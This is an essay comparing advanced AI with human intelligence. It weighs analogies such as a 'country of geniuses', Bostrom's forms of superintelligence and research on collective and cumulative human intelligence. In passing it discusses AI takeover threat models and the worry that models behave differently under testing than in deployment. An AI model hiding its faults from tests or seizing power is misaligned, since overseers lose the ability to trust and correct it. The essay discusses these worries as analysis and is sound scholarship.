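# Comparing advanced AI with human intelligence: what the analogies show and where they fail

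## What is being compared, and what an analogy can prove

Advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or exceed skilled humans at most intellectual work, has very little history. People who want to predict its effects therefore compare it with things they know better, such as a brilliant scientist, a large population of such scientists, a company, or the human species. They infer what AI will do from what these have done. The comparisons leave some writers reassured, others alarmed, and some both.

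Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has used the same analogy to describe both the benefits and the dangers of AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of one AI model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working on disease, mental illness and poverty. Its sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented as a warning to the world, repeated the definition and supposed that 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere on Earth around 2027. It cast the reader as national security advisor to a major state, and Amodei thinks a competent advisor would report perhaps the gravest security threat in a century.

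The two essays do not contradict each other, since a country can export medicines and also threaten its neighbours. But if the same description can lead to both conclusions, it is not enough to support either. Each conclusion needs a further reason why such a population would produce cures or do harm. Amodei partly concedes this when he says the analogy is imperfect because the geniuses' motives could range from complete obedience to something alien. Only the first of his five dangers depends on what the geniuses themselves want. In the second and third, they follow orders, and the danger comes from whoever gives them.

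### Four source cases and three forms of superintelligence

The source case of an analogy is the known thing, and the target case is the thing about which someone wants to learn. Four source cases recur in writing about advanced AI:

- *One exceptional person*, such as a Nobel laureate. The comparison concerns the quality of a single mind, which still has one body and twenty-four hours in its day.
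- *A population of exceptional people*, as in Amodei's country. Numbers now matter, and so do the ways in which members differ, quarrel and refuse.
- *An organisation*: a company, a ministry, a laboratory. Here people work under a division of labour, with rules and somebody in charge.
- *Humanity as a whole*, including the dead and what they left behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this source case when he wrote that humanity owes its dominant position to the ingenuity of its brains and not to its muscles or teeth. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, credited those brains with social organisation and with the build-up of science and technology, "for better and worse".

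It is easy to switch between these without noticing. Most brilliant physicists lead harmless lives, but that is a fact about individuals, and we can't infer from it how a state full of them would treat its neighbours. Humans dominate other animals as a species with a long inheritance of tools and knowledge, so it would be a mistake to credit any one clever human with the same power.

We also need to distinguish between kinds of machine intelligence. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them.

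A *speed* superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. For example, it might take two seconds to write a memo that would take a lawyer two days, even if the memo is no better than the lawyer's. A *collective* superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. It does best on tasks that split into parts, such as checking an enormous computer program, where thousands of workers can each take one section. Adding members or organising them better improves it. A *quality* superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. This is modelled on the gap between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee could not produce a proof in algebra even with extra time or the help of a million other chimpanzees.

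The guide compares this to baking, where a better baker might bake the same cake sooner, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. It also shows that the forms can give different results, using the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone who ran at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only somewhat sooner. Bostrom thinks the forms differ in what they can do directly, but that each could eventually bring about the others, so in the long run they could all achieve the same things.

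The human source cases cover these forms unevenly. An exceptional person gives some idea of quality, but only to a small degree. Populations and organisations illustrate the collective form. No human case illustrates speed, because nobody has met a person who thinks ten times as fast as everyone else. Amodei's country combines all three advantages, with millions of Nobel-level members working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The speed figure is loose. In 2026 he wrote of AI running "hundreds of times faster than humans" and, in the same sentence, gave his country ten actions for each human one. Someone who pictures a country will think of its talent and size, but may well forget its speed.

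### From the cleverest man to a country

The human standard in these definitions has risen over sixty years. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good used a single person as the standard, defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

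Bostrom at first kept the individual as his measure. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, whose first version dates from December 1997, defines superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes "the best human brains" in almost any field, including scientific invention, wisdom and social skill. A later version adds that companies and the scientific community do not qualify. By 2014 his definition mentioned only "humans", and he allowed for a collective superintelligence made of many lesser minds. Amodei again started from an outstanding individual, the Nobel Prize winner, and then imagined several million of them.

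A critic has more to check with each change. Someone questioning Good's definition need only ask what a single mind could do, but someone questioning Amodei's must also ask how the members work together, who governs them, and whether a million copies of one model behave like a million people.

### How an argument from analogy works

Stripped down, an analogical argument has this form:

1. The source has features A, B and C.
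2. The source also has feature Q.
3. The target has A, B and C.
4. So the target probably has Q as well.

The conclusion of an argument from analogy does not follow logically, and a longer list of shared features does not by itself make it more likely. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse sorted the features into three groups. The *positive analogy* consists of features that source and target are known to share, the *negative analogy* of those in which they are known to differ, and the *neutral analogy* of those whose status is still open. Her example compared gas molecules with billiard balls. Motion and collision belong to the positive analogy, while colour belongs to the negative analogy because balls have it and molecules do not. Physicists learn something by checking the remaining, neutral features, which is what makes an analogy useful.

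In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), the philosopher Paul Bartha set two conditions for such a projection to be plausible. First, the source must have a definite connection between the shared features and the projected one, and for predictions about how things behave, that connection must be causal. Second, there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no known difference that would break it. Resemblances that play no part in causing Q do not make the projection more plausible, however many there are.

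Benjamin Franklin's work on lightning illustrates both conditions. In 1749 he listed a dozen features that lightning shares with the "electric fluid" he produced in his laboratory, including the colour of its light, its fast and crooked motion, its loud crack and its conduction by metal. He knew that pointed metal draws the laboratory charge, guessed that it would draw lightning too, and called for an experiment. In 1752 French experimenters took sparks from a tall iron rod under a thundercloud. Conduction by metal was the shared feature that best supported Franklin's inference, because it bears on how a charge behaves near a metal point, while the colour and the noise added little.

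Franklin drew a second conclusion from the same comparison. In his experiments, a pointed conductor silently drained a charged object from several inches away, so he hoped that pointed rods on roofs would drain thunderclouds and prevent lightning. They don't, because a cloud is too far away and recharges much faster than a rod can drain it. Lightning rods protect a house by taking the strike and carrying it to the ground. The difference in scale made Franklin's second conclusion wrong but didn't affect the first, and he couldn't have worked out which would fail from a general judgment about whether lightning "is like" a laboratory spark.

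In Hesse's terms, the positive analogy for Amodei's country consists of skill at intellectual work, large numbers and the ability to cooperate, although Amodei includes these by definition and nobody has observed them all together. The lack of bodies and the difference in speed belong to the negative analogy. What the geniuses want belongs to the neutral analogy. The fear that they might seize power for themselves depends on what they want, and so do the cures, because the geniuses would have to be willing to do medical research.

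### The complaint that analogies pose as arguments

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has objected to most of the analogies people use about AI risk. He collected examples from prominent speakers, who had likened AI to a superior alien species, an engineered virus, nuclear weapons, a sorcerer's apprentice and an actress playing a part. He thinks such analogies give audiences the impression that the speaker has a specific and credible model of how AI will behave, when often no model exists. He accepts that they can explain a concept or illustrate a thought, but objects that people take them as evidence.

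Barnett objected most strongly to how analogies are selected. One common comparison is to people raising a baby chimpanzee, which is cute when young but as an adult may tear their faces off. Barnett asked why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-raised creature *could* turn on its keepers, but anyone claiming that AI is *likely* to do so has to explain why the chimpanzee is the right comparison. He made the same point about evolution. Some writers argue that natural selection favoured reproduction yet produced humans who pursue other things, and that AI training may fail in a similar way. Barnett asked why they chose evolution over the learning that each human does within a lifetime. He thought analogies can count as evidence when they serve as members of a reference class, but that one must then look for all the relevant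 cases, not only those that support the argument.

One commenter argued that Barnett's own forecast, in which AIs are "born directly into our society", socially integrated and offering friendship, reassures only because it makes the reader think of children. Barnett answered that he had labelled it an evocative picture and not an argument. He had, but the exchange suggests that the habit of using analogies is hard to break. Another commenter objected that Barnett's forecast, which he called a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends, also rests on intuition and leaves its reasoning unstated. A third refused to rank source cases at all. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields with shaking strings even though the two are mostly unlike, and what matters is the point the comparison serves.

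The most useful reply proposed replacing "must" with "may". Suppose someone compares aligning an AI (getting its goals and conduct to match what people intend) to steering a rocket. The comparison shouldn't persuade anyone that humanity is doomed without better steering, but it does direct attention to a known class of control problems, each with its own assumptions, and we can then check whether AI meets them. I doubt Barnett would disagree. His criticism holds for analogies offered as evidence of what is likely, while most of the commenters were defending analogies as a source of ideas to investigate.

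In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak made a similar complaint about articles that say "AI is nothing new because it is just like X". He equally distrusts the alarming claim that AI will certainly cause some outcome because it is just like X. His example is the word "computer", which once meant a person whose job was to calculate. Machines took over the name and then the job, so the comparison was accurate, but replacing human calculators was a tiny part of how computers changed work.

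Barak also shows how a comparison can be true and still mislead. Critics of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have called them "stochastic parrots" that stitch together sequences of words without reference to meaning. Barak grants that training rewards a model for reproducing the patterns of its training text. But he calculated from the published figures for GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, that its largest version was only slightly better at this than a version about a thirteenth of its size. The larger model gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of roughly 17.7%, against 14% for the smaller one. On three-digit subtraction, the larger model scored 94.2% and the smaller one 9.2%, so their similar skill at reproducing text was a poor guide to what they could do.

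Barak treats the comparisons he favours the same way. He thinks human learning is a better metaphor for modern AI than classical statistics. That metaphor suggests that AI systems, like schoolchildren, should benefit greatly from starting with easy material, but when he wrote, he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration that they do. He accepts only narrower claims, such as that one aspect of AI is like X, or that particular systems, used in a particular way, are like X.

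### The complaint that "AI is different" excuses everything

A writer who treats every comparison as suspect can dismiss any inconvenient precedent. *But AI is Different* (2026) accuses people who worry about AI of doing this, and gives three examples. When sceptics point out that humans have controlled coerced populations for millennia, the worriers answer that slaves had human goals and limited power, while a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When sceptics say that humans and chimpanzees do not single-mindedly maximise anything, the worriers reply that enough intelligence will find something to maximise. And when sceptics say that current systems do not improve themselves, because progress depends on physical computing hardware, the worriers reply that a smarter system would find a way round the hardware shortage.

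The writer argues that the premise "AI is different" cannot be refuted, because the AI under discussion is assumed to be unlike any past case, intelligent enough to overcome every obstacle, and described vaguely enough to differ in whatever way the argument needs. No observation can then change anyone's mind, and the writer blames this for why some well-informed people put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and others at 50%. The writer also argues for humility, since historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and armchair predictions about an unprecedented machine should be less reliable still.

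The diagnosis fits the first two examples better than the third, because people can measure whether AI helps to build better AI. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and already speeding up work on its next models, and Axios put AI's share of the programming at 90%. These are a company's statements about itself, and writing code is only one part of research. Still, they are observations, and they count against the sceptic's claim that current systems show no self-improvement at all.

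In a comment on the essay, a self-described AI agent called Luci argued that the argument from humility also rules out confidence that AI belongs in a particular reference class. On this view, grouping AI with past technology panics is as speculative as exempting it from them. Luci concluded that, with so much at stake, wide uncertainty favours caution over dismissal. The first point seems right, but the conclusion needs a further premise about the downsides of caution, which the comment does not supply.

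The choice of comparison also affects policy. *AI is Not Normal Technology* reports the view of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that treating AI as a normal technology leads to fundamentally different safeguards from treating it as humanlike. A second comment on *But AI is Different* suggests how to choose between the comparisons. Its writer thought that earlier technologies are a fairly good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but a bad guide to whether it will take over all intellectual work. Electricity and television never did so, but they had no means of doing so, and AI has a much clearer one.

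### Naming the mechanism

That comment contains the test for a comparison between human and machine intelligence, which is whether AI has the mechanism that produced the result among humans. This is Bartha's requirement put as a question, and it answers both complaints. Barnett wanted a model behind the image, and a mechanism is a small model. *But AI is Different* was meant to stop people from inventing differences on demand, and under this test a difference counts only if it interferes with the mechanism. A machine's lack of a body doesn't affect whether its proofs are correct, but it matters a great deal if the human result came about because people fear prison.

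Barnett's two animals, the golden retriever and the chimpanzee, can serve as a test case. Golden retrievers are safe around children largely because people bred from the tamer dogs for thousands of years, while a chimpanzee in a suburban house comes from wild stock. AI models are closer to the dog in this respect, because developers also select for good conduct by training models towards the behaviour they want, testing them and correcting what they dislike. But a breeder sees how a dog behaves all day and for years, whereas developers rely heavily on tests. Amodei warns that these may miss a fault from training, because models behave differently in different circumstances. AI therefore shares part of the mechanism that makes dogs safe, and it remains an open question whether selecting for good behaviour in tests also produces it outside them. Researchers can investigate this question, unlike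 the question of whether AI is "really" a chimpanzee.

If an AI lacks the mechanism that produced the human result, the comparison no longer supports its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, because something else in the machine may have the same effect, but anyone who asserts it then has to say what that something is. In other cases, people disagree about what caused the human result, as they do about the end of slavery, and the comparison is at most as certain as the historical explanation it relies on. Where no human has ever had the relevant feature, such as thinking at a hundred times the normal speed, there is no human result to explain, and the case has to rest on direct argument about the machines.

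## How human groups came to know and do more than any individual

Humans dominate other animals as a species, and the intelligence of individual people explains only part of that. The researcher Katja Grace (2022) illustrates this in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* with two imaginary people, a Stone Age genius named Alice and a present-day American of average intelligence named Bob. Fetching water could take Alice a day of hard work, while Bob can order imported drinks, furniture and electronics, and look up almost anything. Bob's power comes from the use of intelligence, mostly by Alice and the many people who lived between her time and his.

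Along with knowledge and objects, Bob has inherited the means to coordinate with far more people than Alice can. The most coordination Alice sees might be an occasional meeting where several tribes trade, while Bob has banks, instant messaging and the internet. Grace adds that geniuses in Bob's society live much as people of average intelligence do.

The example shows that, among humans, what someone can do depends far more on the society they live in than on how clever they are. It doesn't show that individual intelligence is unimportant, because Alice and Bob both have human brains. A chimpanzee raised in Bob's house could make almost no use of the society around it. So we can't infer from the example what to expect from a mind that differs from Bob's as much as Bob's differs from a chimpanzee's.

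Grace argues that we shouldn't expect a machine merely as smart as a human to do much better than Alice unless it also has something like the benefits Bob gets from society. But AI systems can read much of what people have written, and she guesses that they will be better than humans at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating. Some knowledge isn't in writing. People pick up habits by copying each other, and a factory contains the intellectual work of its builders even if its owner couldn't explain it. To judge how far machines could benefit as Bob does, we need to know how groups of people with modest abilities came to achieve so much.

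### Division of labour

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a small pin factory where ten workers divided about eighteen steps among themselves and together made about 48,000 pins a day. He thought an untrained man working alone could hardly make twenty a day, and perhaps not even one. Smith credited the difference to practice at a narrow task, the time saved by not switching between tasks, and the machines people invent once a task is simple enough, so the workers didn't have to be cleverer than other people.

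*Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, lists several ways groups can outperform individuals, two of which are easy to confuse. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one therapist, but none of those patients gets a treatment that a single therapist couldn't have given. A hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any of its doctors could alone, because its staff have different skills. Making a pencil, a well-known example of the same thing, takes logging, mining, chemistry and much else, all of which would take one person a very long time to learn.

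Specialization also reduces the work of learning, because teaching someone a method usually takes less effort than having them discover it. Once one member of a group has solved a problem, the others can skip most of the work. A group therefore gains from dividing up its research as well as its production, provided that its members can explain what they found and the others believe them.

### Catching one another's mistakes

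AI Impacts describes an experiment, published by Marjorie Shaw in 1932, that compared individuals with groups of four on logical, spatial and verbal problems. On the problems that anyone solved, the groups did substantially better, mostly because they succeeded much more often. On the last two problems, which nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and they were usually rejected by someone other than the person who had made them. People seem to find it easier to see the faults in someone else's idea than in their own.

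Other early experiments gave similar results. Groups made fewer false moves in mazes than individuals and needed fewer attempts at guessing games like "twenty questions". In a 1938 study, groups were better than individuals at solving crosswords but not at making them, possibly because a solver can check a word against the clue and the crossing letters, while someone making a crossword has to fit many choices together with no single right answer to check against.

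Groups can correct errors this way only if at least one member sees the error. When most people share a wrong intuition, as they often do about probability, groups tend to settle on the intuitive answer. Averaging people's independent estimates can also reduce error, but only under certain statistical conditions.

### Prices and dispersed knowledge

In both of these mechanisms, people talk to each other or at least work under one roof. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an argument against central planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek described how people who never meet can use each other's knowledge. Much of the knowledge an economy needs, he wrote, concerns particular circumstances of time and place, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes constantly, so no planner could collect it in time to use it.

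Hayek's example was tin. Suppose a major source of tin disappears, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. The few people who know about this bid for the remaining supply, and the price rises. Manufacturers elsewhere see the higher price and use less tin or switch to a substitute. The switch raises the price of the substitute, so its users economise too. Soon people all over the world have adjusted to the shortage, although hardly any of them know what caused it, since they only needed to know that tin had become more expensive.

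Markets may not need very intelligent traders to work well. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder simulated a market in which computer programs made random bids and offers, subject only to a rule against trading at a loss. The programs captured nearly all the possible gains from trade, about as much as human traders did in the same market. This suggests that some of the efficiency we might credit to clever traders comes from the market's rules, although the simulated market was very simple and real traders also have to decide what to produce and invest in.

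Prices also leave out needs that people can't pay to meet and harms that sellers don't have to pay for. A hungry person with no money doesn't raise the price of bread, and if a factory can pollute a river for free, the price of its goods won't reflect the damage.

### Cumulative culture

The difference between Alice and Bob depends most of all on cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge and tools over generations beyond what any one person could invent. Each generation learns what the last one knew, improves parts of it and passes it on. But people copy imperfectly, so skills can also decay.

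The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model of this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He wanted to explain why the people of Tasmania, after rising seas had separated them from mainland Australia, appeared to have lost skills such as making bone tools. In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most fall short, but their results vary, and a few do better than the person they copied. The average skill *z* then changes in each generation by

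Δz = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is the typical loss in copying, β measures how widely the learners' results vary, N is the number of people who learn from one another, and ε is a constant of about 0.58. The larger the population, the further its best performer is likely to be above the average, and this lead grows with the logarithm of N. Average skill rises if the lead is greater than the loss in copying, but falls if it is smaller, even though everyone is copying the best person they can find.

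Setting the change to zero gives the minimum population needed to sustain a skill: N = e^(α/β − ε). If the typical loss is five times the spread, the skill survives only if at least about 83 people share it. For a harder skill, where the loss is seven times the spread, the minimum is about 616. These ratios are illustrative, but they show that a modest increase in difficulty requires a much larger population. In this model, a group that shrinks can lose its most difficult techniques without any of its members becoming less intelligent.

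The biologist Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested the idea in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013). According to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*, they randomly assigned 366 male students to groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. The students watched a video showing how to draw an arrowhead or a fishing net, then had 15 attempts to make either tool in a computer game. The game scored each design by how much food it would catch, and the net was harder to make but could earn more. After each attempt, players saw the other group members' scores and had 40 seconds to study how one of them had built his tool.

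*Bigger groups make better tools*, from Science News Explores, describes a game in which most players began with tools worse than the ones shown in a video. By the end, groups of eight and sixteen had tools as good as the video's or better. Larger groups were also more likely to still be making both of the game's two kinds of tool. But groups of sixteen did about as well as groups of eight, so the benefit of size may level off, at least over 15 rounds of a simple game.

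Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data behind this finding and concluded that larger groups performed worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues replied that researchers can analyse such data at the level of the individual, the group or both, and should draw conclusions only about the level they analysed. The distinction matters because the best of sixteen people will usually beat the best of two, even if nobody learns from anyone else. But for a society that needs to preserve a technique, the best performers may be the ones who matter, because the next generation can copy them.

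### Toolkits in Oceania

Islands offer a test outside the laboratory, because the sea limits how many people can learn from each other. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of tools that ten island societies used for fishing and gathering seafood, and compared the counts with population estimates from around the time of early European contact. All ten societies lived partly from the sea, so differences in environment were less likely to explain differences in their tools. Kline and Boyd also rated how much contact each society had with others, since techniques can spread between islands.

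Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and more complex ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, while Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only five and a half times as many kinds of tools, which fits a model in which the effect of population depends on its logarithm. The Trobriand Islands were one exception, with only 19 kinds of tools despite having about 8,000 people and plenty of contact with their neighbours. With only ten societies in the comparison, one or two cases like this can change the result considerably.

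Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected the general claim in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Their first main objection was that Henrich's result depends on learners being able to find and copy the most skilled person. When they simulated learners who copied only their parents, a random person or the majority, the link between population size and complexity disappeared. Their second was that the link is missing from much of the evidence on real societies, especially hunter-gatherers.

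Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. The group included Kline and Derex, so they were largely defending their own work. On the first objection, they pointed out that Henrich's original paper had already covered learners who copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time and otherwise copy their parents. Mixing the two kinds of copying multiplies the right-hand side of the equation by *p*, so skill changes more slowly, but the minimum population stays the same unless *p* is zero. They also cited evidence that people look for skilled people to learn from. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, young people learn first from their parents and later from great hunters.

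This seems a good answer to the first objection, but the second is harder to settle. Mark Collard, one of Vaesen's co-authors, had found evidence on both sides. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 farming and herding societies and found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits, even after accounting for the risk of food shortages. An earlier study by Collard's team had found no such relationship among 34 hunter-gatherer societies. Henrich and colleagues replied that census population is the wrong measure, because their theory depends on how many people share information, and hunter-gatherer bands often have extensive contact with their neighbours. That may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who finds no link can always suppose that the wrong population was counted.

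Cause and effect may also run both ways among farmers, because better tools produce more food, and more food can support more people. It is therefore doubtful that population size alone explains cultural complexity, and Henrich and colleagues say that nobody expects it to. Both sides still accept the basic claim about cumulative culture, that people inherit most of their techniques. They disagree about how much population size determines how far these techniques develop.

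### Whether a group has an intelligence of its own

These mechanisms all involve groups that are good at particular tasks. Psychologists have also asked whether some groups are better than others at almost everything, as some individuals are. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, called *g* or general intelligence, which typically accounts for 30–50% of the variation in test scores.

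In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for the same pattern in groups, using two studies with 699 people in total. In the first, they randomly formed 40 groups of three, measured each member's intelligence, and had the groups work for up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiation. A single factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation between groups, and the next factor for 18%. The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave almost the same figures.

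Each study ended with a harder task to test what *c* could predict. In the first, the groups played checkers against a computer, and their *c* scores had a correlation of 0.52 with their results (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The correlations for the average intelligence of the members (0.18) and for that of the most intelligent member (0.13) were not statistically significant. The second study used an architectural design problem. Among 63 people who did it alone, intelligence had a correlation of 0.33 with performance, but among groups the average intelligence of members was again not a significant predictor.

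Groups had higher *c* scores when members took turns speaking more equally and scored well on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the eyes test. Team spirit, motivation and satisfaction did not predict *c*. But the eyes test may be a weak measure. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) notes that many people score near the top, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

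Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the factor. Bates and Gupta (2016), in *Smart groups of smart people*, attributed it to the members' intelligence, which explained about 80% of the differences between groups in their data. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, reviewed 19 samples and found that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Across the eight samples (857 groups) that tested *c* against a separate task, the pooled correlation was 0.26, half of what the checkers study had found. The correlation for members' average intelligence was 0.06, but this came from only five samples, and three earlier pooled analyses had found 0.28.

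The strongest evidence for *c* comes from *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, which predicted how groups did on other tasks. How members worked together best predicted *c*, followed by their individual skill and then the make-up of the group. But Woolley co-wrote the paper, and Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that it covers only the team's own studies with one set of online tests. In their own small experiment, with 85 students in 29 groups, two factors fitted the data better than one. They also cite a review that found a single factor for well-structured tasks such as logic puzzles, but several factors for tasks that involve planning, conflict or creativity.

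It is therefore uncertain whether groups have a general intelligence like an individual's. There is more agreement that a group's performance depends on how its members work together. Barlow, one of the sceptics, also concludes in *Collective intelligence is not necessarily present in virtual groups* that the task and the way people communicate matter more than their intelligence.

The low correlations in these experiments do not imply that replacing every member with a Nobel laureate would make no difference. Woolley's team formed its groups at random, so average intelligence varied less between groups than intelligence varies between individuals. Even a strong effect of members' intelligence would be harder to detect among groups that are so alike.

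### When groups do worse

A group can have all the knowledge it needs and still choose badly if its members don't share what they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, most groups chose the best candidate. When each student knew only some of that candidate's strengths, though together they knew all of them, most groups chose someone else. They mainly discussed facts that everyone already had, and these favoured a weaker candidate.

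People also give in to a majority. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. They almost never got this wrong alone, but when they were placed among actors who all gave the same wrong answer, they agreed with the actors about 37% of the time. When one other person in the room gave the right answer, they agreed with the majority only about a quarter as often. To correct its errors, a group needs members who will voice objections, and Asch's subjects often didn't voice theirs.

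Groups may also agree too soon on a merely adequate answer. In one experiment, 81 groups of three and 81 individuals predicted a series of outcomes. When the outcomes were random, the groups did as well as the best individuals. But they did no better than the average individual when the outcomes followed a hidden pattern, because they often settled for always choosing the more frequent outcome and stopped looking for a pattern.

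Working together takes time and effort, and larger groups need more of both. Five people can form 10 pairs, while fifty can form 1,225, so a large group can't rely on everyone talking to everyone else. Members may also leave the work to others, although Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2014), in *Effort and Performance*, point out that belonging to a group can also make people feel responsible and try harder. In the "twenty questions" experiments, groups of four did no better than groups of two.

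Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, studied this cost with a game in which each player picked a number, without talking to the others, to make the group's total match a hidden target. After each round, players learned whether their total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much. If everyone corrected the error at once, the group overshot. The game was harder for large groups, but they adapted by falling into different roles, with some players changing their numbers and others keeping theirs steady. Companies and governments assign such roles deliberately, through departments and managers. Fewer people then have to talk to each other, but this can bring back the problem that Stasser and Titus found, because a manager who summarises a department's work for the next level up has to decide what to leave out.

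## The argument that more intelligence will again bring benefit

Groups of people with ordinary brains have learned to cure infections, feed billions and measure the age of the universe. Optimists about AI often start from this record and extend it. Few of them write the argument out, but it has roughly this form:

1. Human intelligence produced most of the gains in health, wealth and knowledge.
2. It did so while spread among many people.
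3. Advanced AI is more of the same kind of thing.
4. So advanced AI will, on balance, bring benefit.

The investor Marc Andreessen gave a well-known version of this argument in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023). He credited human intelligence with science, medicine, art and morality, and with lifting humanity out of subsistence farming. He argued that AI would augment that intelligence and so improve everything that comes from it. *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) discusses his claim that AI can "make everything we care about better".

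Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar case in two essays in 2025. In *Three Observations*, published in February, he wrote that people's drive to understand and create "leads to the world getting better for all of us". He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can tackle complex problems at human level in many fields, in a line of tools that includes electricity, the transistor and the internet. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June, he called intelligence and energy the "fundamental limiters on human progress". He wrote that with plenty of both, and good governance, people could in theory have anything else.

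The second premise may only describe the past, since no single mind ever held most of the world's intelligence, or it may help explain why intelligence did good. Perhaps intelligence did good because many people had it and could copy each other's successes, correct each other's mistakes and resist anyone who tried to rule the rest. If so, we can learn little from the record about AI controlled by one company or government.

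Altman seems to accept this. He wants developers to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He trusts societies to learn from their mistakes and adapt. So his forecast depends on alignment, wide access and good governance, and the four steps above give no reason to expect any of them.

### More capable people, new minds or new connections

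The premise that AI is "more of the same kind of thing" can mean several things, each with its own precedents.

"More intelligence" can mean that AI makes each person more capable. Andreessen imagined a patient AI tutor for every child and an AI assistant for every scientist. *Three Observations* describes AGI as the "biggest lever ever on human willfulness". The obvious precedents are literacy, schooling and the personal computer, all of which left people to decide what to do with their new abilities. But the essay also expresses the hope that by 2035 anyone will be able to use as much intellectual capacity as everyone had combined in 2025. That would include people who want to do harm, and literacy never gave one person the abilities of eight billion.

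More intelligence can also mean that AI adds new minds to society. *Three Observations* describes a hypothetical AI agent that works like a fairly junior software engineer, able to handle tasks of up to a couple of days but needing a lot of supervision, and then extends the scenario to a million such agents in every field of knowledge work. Amodei's "country of geniuses" is the same idea with more talented workers. The precedents are population growth and the training of more scientists, where the new people bring their own wishes as well as their skills.

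The argument can also mean that AI is a new way of connecting human minds. The economist Glen Weyl, of Microsoft Research, took this view in a talk at Harvard in November 2025. "Superintelligence is already all around us: corporations, democracies, religions, cultures," he said, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (December 2025). He meant that these have abilities no individual has, and he wants AI to extend relationships between people in the same way.

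One of Weyl's examples was Kaizen, a practice that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Workers received selected information about the whole production process and their part in it, which helped them improve their own steps. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, so somebody has to judge which information is likely to matter most. Weyl thinks AI systems separated from people are dangerous because they lack the feedback that would keep them stable. He also thinks they are less useful because they play no part in how people produce things.

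His other examples show that connecting people can also do harm. He blames social media for polarising Western societies by favouring divisive voices, and contrasts it with Polis, a tool the Taiwanese government has used to show people how opinions cluster and where seemingly opposed ideas overlap. The effect of using AI to connect people therefore depends on what the system shows them and who decides that.

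*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, Science, 2025) sets out the connecting view in more detail, comparing large AI models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's four authors, wrote separately that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

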